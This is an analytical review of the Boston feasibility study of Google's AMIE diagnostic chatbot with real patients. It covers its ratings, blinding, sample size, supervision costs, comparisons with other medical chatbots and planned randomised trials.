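In the side-by-side comparison, the evaluators rated the two lists of diagnoses as equal in 67 of 98 cases, preferring the clinician's list in 18 and AMIE's in 13. They rated the management plans as equal in 47 cases, preferring the clinician's plan in 26 and AMIE's in 25. Because each result is the middle of three ratings, "equal" can also mean that one evaluator preferred AMIE, one preferred the clinician and the third saw no difference.

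The separate marks show more clearly where the clinicians did better:

| Measure | Highest mark, AMIE | Highest mark, clinicians | Unfavourable, AMIE | Unfavourable, clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plan: safety | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Plan: practicality | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 | 0.003 |
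| Plan: cost effectiveness | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 | 0.004 |

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and more cost-effective, and the other three measures showed no significant difference.

This result is less favourable to AMIE than those from its earlier tests with actors. In a study of simulated repeat visits, Liévin and colleagues found no area of management in which physicians outperformed AMIE. The physicians in that study had to work by text chat, while the Boston clinicians worked in their usual way.

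Brodeur and colleagues attribute the lower marks mainly to AMIE's lack of context, and they also accept that it needs further work on cost and practicality. For example, a clinician who had pressed on the invented patient's spine could reasonably skip a scan that AMIE might recommend based on the patient's typed answers.

### No significant difference is not the same as equal

Brodeur and colleagues conclude that AMIE's diagnoses and plans were similar in overall quality to the clinicians'. The side-by-side ratings are consistent with that, but also with a moderate difference. For the management plans, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in how often each side was rated better runs from about 15 percentage points in the clinicians' favor to about 13 points in AMIE's.

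To show that AMIE was about as good, the researchers would have needed a non-inferiority test, which means deciding beforehand how much worse a new method could be and still be acceptable, then checking whether the data rule out anything worse. Liévin and colleagues reported non-inferiority for AMIE's plans in simulation, but the Boston preprint reports only tests for a difference, which a small study can easily miss.

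The result for appropriateness is the least certain of the three. Clinicians received the highest mark in ten more cases than AMIE, and none of their plans was marked unfavourably. Because the researchers tested five measures, they applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests to reduce the risk of a chance finding. The published p-values appear to include this correction, since a value of 1.0 for safety would otherwise be unlikely. If so, the uncorrected p-value for appropriateness would be about 0.02, below the usual threshold. The correction is good practice, but a larger study might well find that the clinicians' plans were more appropriate.

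The safety ratings were closer, with AMIE's plans and the clinicians' receiving almost the same number of top marks. Two of AMIE's plans and none of the clinicians' received unfavourable ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nobody followed AMIE's plans, so their ratings concern what might have happened if someone had.

### Whether the evaluators could tell which was AMIE

The researchers asked the evaluators to guess which list and plan came from AMIE. The evaluators guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. Brodeur and colleagues describe the second figure as "only 59%" and suggest that future trials could use their blinding method as a model.

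The 59% figure makes the blinding look more successful than it was, because it includes cases where the evaluators made no guess as failures to identify AMIE. When they guessed, they were right about 70% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, or in 42% of all cases.

The preprint does not explain how the evaluators could tell which work was AMIE's. They may have attributed plans that depended on an examination finding to the clinician and plans that covered many possibilities to AMIE. They also rated AMIE's chats, and the transcripts included its possible diagnoses. An evaluator who read a patient's transcript before comparing the lists could have recognised AMIE's list, even after Gemini had tidied it up.

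The effect of this on the ratings is hard to predict. A physician who recognises a chatbot's plan may judge it more harshly, but the evaluators were also co-authors of a paper about that chatbot. One of them, Marc Cohen, shares credit for leading the study. Some evaluators had also been safety supervisors, though never for a patient they rated. Using outside evaluators would have been a simple improvement, since the researchers had already removed the patients' identifying details.

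### Clinicians could use AMIE's work

The comparison was also uneven because the clinicians could read AMIE's report. Brodeur and colleagues say this favoured the physicians, who had the chat transcript and summary as well as the record and the examination. In their view, a fair comparison lets each side work in its most natural way, with AMIE in a text chat and the clinician in an ordinary appointment.

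That is a good answer to the objection that the comparison favored AMIE. The results are still hard to interpret, though, because the clinicians had access to AMIE's answers. If some clinicians read the report and adopted its suggestions, their lists would have become more like AMIE's, and the evaluators would have had more reason to rate the two as equal.

The results therefore compare AMIE working alone with clinicians who could use its help, and do not show how well the same clinicians would have done without it. This affects the comparison of management plans less, because clinicians did not receive AMIE's plan, but a clinician who accepted its diagnosis would probably choose similar tests and treatment. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the single-arm design and the safety arrangements make it difficult to compare AMIE and the clinicians meaningfully.

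### How physicians rated the conversations

The same eight evaluators rated the quality of AMIE's conversations, a primary outcome. They used two sets of criteria from earlier AMIE studies. One, the Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills, covers taking a history, explaining medical information and responding to a patient's concerns. The other covers patient-centred communication, including building a relationship and responding to emotions.

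Evaluators gave AMIE the top mark for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of 98 cases, for asking about other symptoms in 96, and for empathy in 92. Its lowest marks were for background history, with unfavourable ratings for past illnesses in two cases, medications in one and family history in four. Evaluators did not rate family history in 43 cases, where they considered it acceptable for AMIE to have left it out.

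Such high marks make it difficult to tell a good conversation from an excellent one. The evaluators also did not rate any of the clinicians' conversations, so there is no basis for comparison. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been generous because they know how often routine history-taking falls short. They cite research showing that doctors frequently miss important parts of a history and interrupt patients within seconds. If so, the ratings partly reflect the chatbot's advantage of unlimited time rather than its skill.

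The transcripts also show only what AMIE and the patient typed. Evaluators could see whether AMIE asked about medications, but not whether the patient had forgotten one. They gave AMIE no unfavourable ratings for accuracy, even though a supervisor had corrected it about the date of an operation. This rating covered how accurately AMIE explained medical information, so a wrong date in a patient's history may not have counted.

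### How patients rated the conversations

Patients answered four of the same questions as the physicians, about whether AMIE addressed their concerns, checked their understanding, showed empathy and looked after their welfare. Most answered favourably, but patients rated AMIE lower than the physicians did on all four questions. Brodeur and colleagues note that patients and physicians often disagree about the quality of a consultation. The patients' opinion arguably matters more for empathy, because someone reading the transcript can judge whether a reply sounds kind but not whether it helped the patient.

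Patients also completed a questionnaire from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom. They rated AMIE particularly highly for being polite, putting them at ease, listening, and explaining their condition. Fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable answer to any question. A majority said they would be completely happy to use the chatbot again.

Some questions did not suit the study. Patients had to rate how well AMIE involved them in treatment decisions and arranged treatment, although it had instructions to leave both to the clinician. The lower ratings on these questions could mean that AMIE was following its instructions, so they are not evidence of a failure.

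### Attitudes to AI and trust in AMIE

The patients' attitudes to AI became more positive after the chat. The researchers measured this with the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous". Patients completed it before the chat, straight after the supervisor's debrief, and after the visit.

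The average score rose between the first two surveys (p < 0.001) and hardly changed after the visit (p = 0.86). The first p-value means the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, but even a small rise can produce a low p-value if most people's scores move in the same direction. Patients saw AI as more useful and were less concerned about it. According to Hits Radio, the *Lancet* version also reports an improvement.

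The chat may not account for all of the improvement, because the patients had just come from the debrief and knew that the researchers surveying them had provided the chatbot. A comparison group that talked only to the doctor could have shown how much of the change came from AMIE. The improvement lasted until after the visit, which is more encouraging, though the visit took place within days.

Brodeur and colleagues describe the higher scores as an increase in trust, but most of the survey statements concern AI in general, and a person can be impressed by AI without trusting a particular chatbot. Fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE itself was honest and trustworthy, and fewer than half agreed that it would keep their information confidential.

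Few patients disagreed with either statement. Most of the others were neutral or felt unable to answer, which is reasonable after one conversation. Talking to a chatbot can show patients whether it is polite but not where the transcript will go, so better conversation alone is unlikely to settle the question of confidentiality. A clear explanation of who can read the transcript might help more.

Many of the 20 patients interviewed were sceptical at first but came to find AMIE empathetic and easy to understand, and some found it less intimidating than a clinic. They still worried about privacy and about AMIE handling complex or high-risk problems, and they wanted clear limits on its use, such as keeping it to primary care questions and away from emergencies. Of those interviewed, 80% were women and 15% were Black or African American, compared with 68% and 26% of all participants, so their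 views may not represent everyone who used AMIE.

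## Why it was a feasibility study under supervision

A large trial can succeed only if enough people agree to join, the equipment works, and staff do their part in an ordinary working week. A feasibility study checks these things with a small number of patients, so that a serious flaw affects few people and costs little to fix.

AMIE was going to give possible diagnoses to people who were ill, but it had previously talked only with actors and computer-simulated patients. Brodeur and colleagues write that earlier studies of conversational AI with real patients looked back at past visits or covered only advice lines, telehealth and intake chats before a specialist appointment. None, they write, had assessed the safety of a chatbot that ended the conversation by giving the patient possible diagnoses.

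The study had live supervision largely because it showed patients AMIE's diagnoses, and a wrong one could frighten or falsely reassure them. The team could have lowered this risk by withholding the diagnoses, as Google had already done in a simulation, but then the study would not have tested how patients react to them.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, place the Boston study in a sequence that runs from simulations to a large randomised trial. They argue that medical AI should meet high standards of evidence, like other medical interventions. But while a drug stays the same from its first small trial to its last, the Boston patients used two different models in eight months, and Google has changed AMIE again since. Some of the safety evidence may therefore not apply to the version in the next trial.

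A feasibility study is often useful for the problems it finds. In Boston, recruitment was too slow at the original payment, the research servers could not keep up with the larger model, and the emailed reports did not arrive when clinicians were preparing for their visits. Many patients also dropped out of interviews scheduled for after the visit, so the team moved the interviews to straight after the chat. A trial with thousands of patients would have lost far more data while its organisers fixed the same problems.

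Many feasibility studies set a threshold in advance, such as going ahead with a large trial only if at least 80% of participants finish. Brodeur and colleagues call their completion rate of 88% high, which seems fair, but they describe no such threshold.

### Why 100 patients

Brodeur and colleagues planned to stop the study after 100 completed chats or 200 signed consents. They based these limits on the clinic's patient volume and the size of earlier tests with actors. If most people had dropped out after consenting, the study would have ended with fewer than 100 chats, and the dropout rate would have been its main finding.

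Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center registered a different plan, for a pilot with recruitment as its primary endpoint. It was to include 100 to 200 patients and continue until the diagnoses reached saturation, a term from interview research for the point at which new participants add nothing new. Here, that presumably meant no new kinds of diagnosis. The published rule is better because anyone can count completed chats, while researchers have to judge saturation and could stop when the results look good. Primary care is also so varied that 100 patients would probably not have been enough to reach saturation.

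Neither plan rests on a power calculation, which estimates how many patients a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. For two percentages, a common version is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *n* is the number of patients in each group and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected percentages, written as fractions. The 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

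If clinicians felt well prepared for 60% of ordinary visits and AMIE raised this to 75%, a trial would need about 150 patients in each group to detect the improvement. If 1% of patients came to harm in ordinary care and AMIE doubled that to 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, or 4,600 altogether, to detect the increase. That total is more than three times the number of urgent care visits the Boston clinic scheduled during the study, so a trial to detect such harm would need many clinics.

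A hundred patients are enough for planning a larger trial. The 95% confidence interval for the completion rate runs from about 80% to 93%. AMIE's own system failed for five of the 114 people who started, or 4%, with an interval from about 2% to 10%. Researchers could use these figures to decide how many extra patients to recruit and whether the software needed more work first.

### What a study without a comparison group can show

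A study doesn't need a comparison group to measure completion rates and technical failures, because these are features of the procedure itself. The same is largely true of acceptance. It is useful to know if most patients who used AMIE would happily do so again, whatever they think of ordinary care, but this is weak evidence about the people who declined to take part.

Finding out whether AMIE improves patients' health requires comparing patients who used it with similar patients who did not. Most people with new back pain feel better within a couple of months regardless of treatment, so if 80 of 100 patients who had used a chatbot recovered, the chatbot might have helped, made no difference or even slowed some patients' recovery. The most reliable way to get a similar comparison group is to assign patients at random.

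Claims about saving time have the same weakness. Even if the researchers had timed every visit, they would have needed ordinary visits by similar patients for comparison. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients and had one complaint each, so their visits might have been short without AMIE.

Even in a feasibility study, the team could have randomly assigned half the patients to ordinary care. This would have tested whether patients accept random assignment and shown how often similar patients miss appointments or arrive well prepared without AMIE, though not whether AMIE is safe without a supervisor. But with the same number of participants, it would have halved the number of chats, raising the upper limit on the rate of safety stops from about 3% to 6%. Giving AMIE to everyone was reasonable because safety was the most pressing question.

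### Evidence that medical chatbots can cause harm

Brodeur and colleagues justify their caution partly by citing research on other systems. One such study, NOHARM (2025), tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice. Specialists judged which possible tests and treatments would help or harm each patient. The worst model made recommendations that could cause severe harm in about 22% of cases, but the best models were safer than the generalist physicians who took the same test.

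About three-quarters of the errors in NOHARM were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test. Supervisors watching the chats in the Boston study could easily see a false statement, but to notice an omission they had to work out what AMIE should have asked. The study avoided some of the risk that NOHARM measured because AMIE's management plans went only to the researchers.

The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health's triage found that the chatbot underestimated the urgency of about half of emergencies. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes the test, which Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues ran. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case in 16 versions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians independently sorted the cases into four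 levels of urgency, from non-urgent to emergency, and the researchers judged the chatbot against their ratings.

The 960 responses come from only 60 underlying cases, so they provide less evidence than responses to 960 separate cases would. The chatbot also responded only once to each version, whereas a real patient might add details or answer questions. This partly supports OpenAI's objection that the test did not reflect typical use. OpenAI also told Pulse that it continually updates the model. Azeem Majeed, a professor of primary care at Imperial College London, warned in comments published by Pulse that such tools could give people false reassurance in an emergency and are not yet reliable enough to guide decisions about seeking urgent care.

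The AAFP is more positive about low-stakes uses, such as thinking of possible causes for symptoms and preparing questions for a doctor's visit. AMIE's task in Boston was similar to these, because the clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies and every patient had an appointment. The danger would be greater if people used the chatbot to decide whether they needed an appointment.

These studies came too late to influence the decision to supervise every chat, which Google had announced in December 2024. They suggest that the decision was right, but the original reason for it was that nobody knew how AMIE would behave with real patients.

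### Other ways to supervise a medical chatbot

Brodeur and colleagues describe several other arrangements. They differ mainly in how much a patient can read before a person has checked it:

| System | Who checks | What they check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | A physician | The whole chat | As it happens |
| Mo | A physician | Every reply | Within 15 minutes |
| Therabot | The research team | Every reply | After the patient receives it |
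| AMIE in Google's simulation | A physician | The history, diagnoses and plan | Before the patient receives any advice |

Mo is a chatbot that the French health insurer Alan built into its medical advice service. In a three-week trial, Mo handled 298 conversations, and physicians rated 95% of them good or excellent. A physician has to rate each of its replies within 15 minutes. One physician can check several conversations in that time, which is impossible when watching a single patient's screen. But a patient with chest pain could act on a bad answer before the rating arrives.

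Therabot offers support for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. In a trial with 210 adults, the researchers monitored all of its messages and contacted participants if a reply was inappropriate or someone seemed to be in immediate danger. Participants could use Therabot from home for weeks, so watching every conversation live would have needed staff around the clock. Reviewing messages afterwards takes fewer staff but delays the response, which is serious when someone mentions suicide.

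Other companies limit what the AI may do. According to Brodeur and colleagues, Hippocratic AI's agents stick to low-risk, non-diagnostic tasks and hand over to a nurse when necessary. In a virtual urgent care service, licensed clinicians review the AI's transcripts, and patients can get prescriptions only after a physician's review. An earlier symptom checker from the British company Babylon had no such safeguards, and critics worried about missed diagnoses.

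Included Health, an American virtual care company, has tried matching caution to the risk of the question. In a seven-week pilot, it gave half of the patients an assistant that could answer standard-risk questions itself, while staff manually reviewed every clinical conversation each day. Unnecessary handovers to staff for standard-risk questions fell by 65%, and patients were about as satisfied as those in the comparison group. Through daily review, staff can find patterns of error and call a patient if needed, but the review comes too late for an emergency, so the arrangement depends on sorting questions correctly by risk.

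#### The version in which a physician approves all advice

Google's own alternative goes further than any of these in keeping unchecked advice from patients. AMIE takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give individual medical advice. It then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads and edits these, then decides what the patient will receive. Schaekermann and Chen call this asynchronous oversight because the physician does not have to be present during the chat.

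The researchers tested the arrangement in 60 scenarios with patient actors. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians took histories by text under the same ban on giving advice, then passed their work to an overseeing physician. AMIE's histories, summaries, diagnoses and plans were better than theirs, and the overseeing physicians made better final decisions when working from AMIE's material. Overseeing AMIE took physicians less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier AMIE study.

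The comparison put the clinicians at a disadvantage because they do not normally question patients without giving any advice. Nurse practitioners have to suppress years of habit to follow this rule, which a chatbot can follow easily. The results show that the arrangement can work in simulation, but they probably exaggerate AMIE's advantage.

This design would have prevented at least one of the problems in Boston. A physician who saw cancer on AMIE's list could have removed it, or explained how unlikely it was, before the patient read it. But a physician who reads the chat only afterwards cannot step in if a patient becomes distressed or describes an emergency. The patient also has to wait for an answer, and may still have to wait for the appointment. For a clinic that mainly wants a good history before a visit, keeping the diagnoses for the physician seems the better choice, because discussing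 them with the patient carries the most risk and clinicians found the history most useful.

### What live supervision costs

A physician cannot see other patients while watching a chat. If each session took half an hour of the supervisor's time, including set-up and the debrief, watching a chat before each of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits would take 726 hours over the eight months. That is about 21 hours a week, or more than half of a full-time post.

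The arrangement was unlikely to save physicians time overall. A primary care visit in the United States lasts about 20 minutes, so even if AMIE's report made the visit unnecessary, supervising the chatbot would have taken more physician time than the visit itself. Reading each transcript for three minutes afterwards would take about 73 hours, a tenth of the time needed for live supervision. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that their method is resource-intensive and present it as a gold standard for safety rather than a model for everyday care.

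On the same assumption, supervising the 100 completed chats would have taken about 50 hours. Supervisors corrected or added something in up to six chats, so physicians spent an average of more than eight hours supervising for each chat in which they stepped in. Most of their remarks probably could have waited until after the chat. Someone could have corrected the wrong surgery date at any point before the visit. The patient whose symptoms might have meant an emergency needed a quick response, but a check within 15 minutes might have been enough.

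That calculation relies on results the researchers could not have known beforehand. If AMIE had given dangerous advice to one patient in 20, the supervisors would have been those patients' main protection, and 50 hours of supervision would have been easily justified. Live supervision also let the team record problems that a transcript might not show, such as patients struggling with the set-up. It took a lot of time for the harm it turned out to prevent, but it was a sensible choice for a first test.

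The difficult decision is when to stop supervising. One approach would be to give the saved transcripts to physicians who don't know what the supervisors did and see whether they notice the same problems. This would require no new patients, but the test would be weak because there are at most six corrections or additions to find, and it would miss anything the original supervisors had missed.

Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to identify cases that AI could handle with a "human on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when necessary, rather than a "human in the loop", who has to approve its decisions. AMIE's own confidence would be a poor guide for identifying these cases. Sorting cases by type of complaint, as Included Health sorts questions by risk, seems more promising, but the system would also have to detect when a patient changes the subject.

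### Two randomised trials

In the trial of PreA in China, which *Nature Medicine* published in January 2026, researchers randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or go without it. Comparing these groups let them attribute the shorter consultations to the chatbot, whereas the Boston researchers had only clinicians' impressions. The PreA researchers could also examine whether staff help made a difference, although helping a patient use a chatbot is different from watching for danger.

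The trial measured efficiency and people's experience of the consultation. It did not establish whether patients received better diagnoses or recovered sooner. The time saved was a little over a minute per patient, which is a lot for a specialist who sees many patients a day. The saving could be larger or smaller in an American clinic, where visits are much longer and start from a fuller medical record.

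Google's own randomised trial is a partnership with Included Health. Schaekermann and Chen announced it on February 3, 2026, a month before the Boston preprint appeared, and wrote that the Boston study had already given strong indications of safety. The new trial still needed ethics board approval. Google Research later described it as approved, and Google had launched it by June, according to Google's *amie for disease management in nature*. In August, Palepu and Schaekermann said it was ongoing.

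The trial recruits consenting patients from across the United States and compares the AI with standard clinical practice in virtual care. Its scope seems broader than the Boston study's, since Schaekermann and Chen want to learn how well the AI manages "patient interactions in real-world virtual care workflows". The AI draws on AMIE and on Google's research into personal health data and online health searches, so it may differ considerably from the chatbot the Boston patients used.

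In Boston, many clinicians could physically examine the patient, but AMIE could not. Virtual care makes the comparison more even in this respect because a clinician on a video call can't do a physical examination either, although they can still see the patient and ask them to press on a sore spot. Results from virtual care will be less relevant to clinics that see patients in person.

Schaekermann and Chen give no sample size and do not describe how clinicians will supervise the AI. The supervision matters as much as the random assignment. If a physician watches or approves everything in the AI group, the trial will measure the effect of the AI and the physician together, and a good result would not show how the AI performs with less oversight. If the supervision is lighter than in Boston, the trial could answer more, but it would also expose patients to more risk on the basis of 100 chats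 in which no one had an emergency.

### An outside view of the *Lancet* paper

Victoria Tzortziou Brown of the Royal College of GPs welcomed the study because so much of the earlier evidence came from simulated cases. In comments published by Hits Radio, she called the early findings interesting. Her main reservations were that the study was small, closely supervised, and took place in a single American practice.

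Brodeur and colleagues had answered both points in the preprint. Their view that 100 patients are enough holds for common problems but not for rare ones. On location, they argue that a busy academic clinic in a large city probably resembles other clinics in its working pressures and range of illnesses. This answer is weaker, because a teaching clinic with 110 residents and a research team that phones patients and emails reports is not much like a small family practice in Britain or rural America.

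The researchers largely agree with Tzortziou Brown about supervision. Hits Radio quotes them as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". The *Lancet* paper also seems more careful about safety than the preprint, and its wording fits the evidence better. In the preprint's abstract, the researchers say that the study demonstrates "initial feasibility, safety, and user acceptance". In the passage that Hits Radio quotes from the *Lancet* paper, they claim only initial feasibility and treat conversation safety as one measure of it.

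Tzortziou Brown wants larger, independent studies that compare such tools with current care before the National Health Service adopts them. She would like these studies to cover safety, inequalities, family doctors' workload and whether patients do better. The researchers also call for work on diagnostic safety, communication between patients and clinicians, workload, cost and how much oversight safe use requires. Cost depends partly on oversight, and a chatbot that needs a physician for every conversation would be too expensive for most clinics.

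The two positions differ most clearly on independence. Google developed AMIE and is a partner in the Included Health trial, so that trial will compare AMIE with current care but will not be the independent test that Tzortziou Brown asks for. Researchers outside Google cannot easily run one while the prompts and code remain private. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues say they will work with research partners, regulators and healthcare providers on further testing. An independent team could evaluate AMIE under such an arrangement if Google gave the team access to the system and control over the design, analysis and publication.

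Tzortziou Brown also asks for appropriate regulation and clear clinical accountability. In Boston, the treating clinician remained responsible for care, while a different physician supervised the chat and corrected AMIE's mistakes. A clinic that replaced live supervision with a later review would have to decide who is responsible for what a patient reads, and perhaps acts on, before the review.
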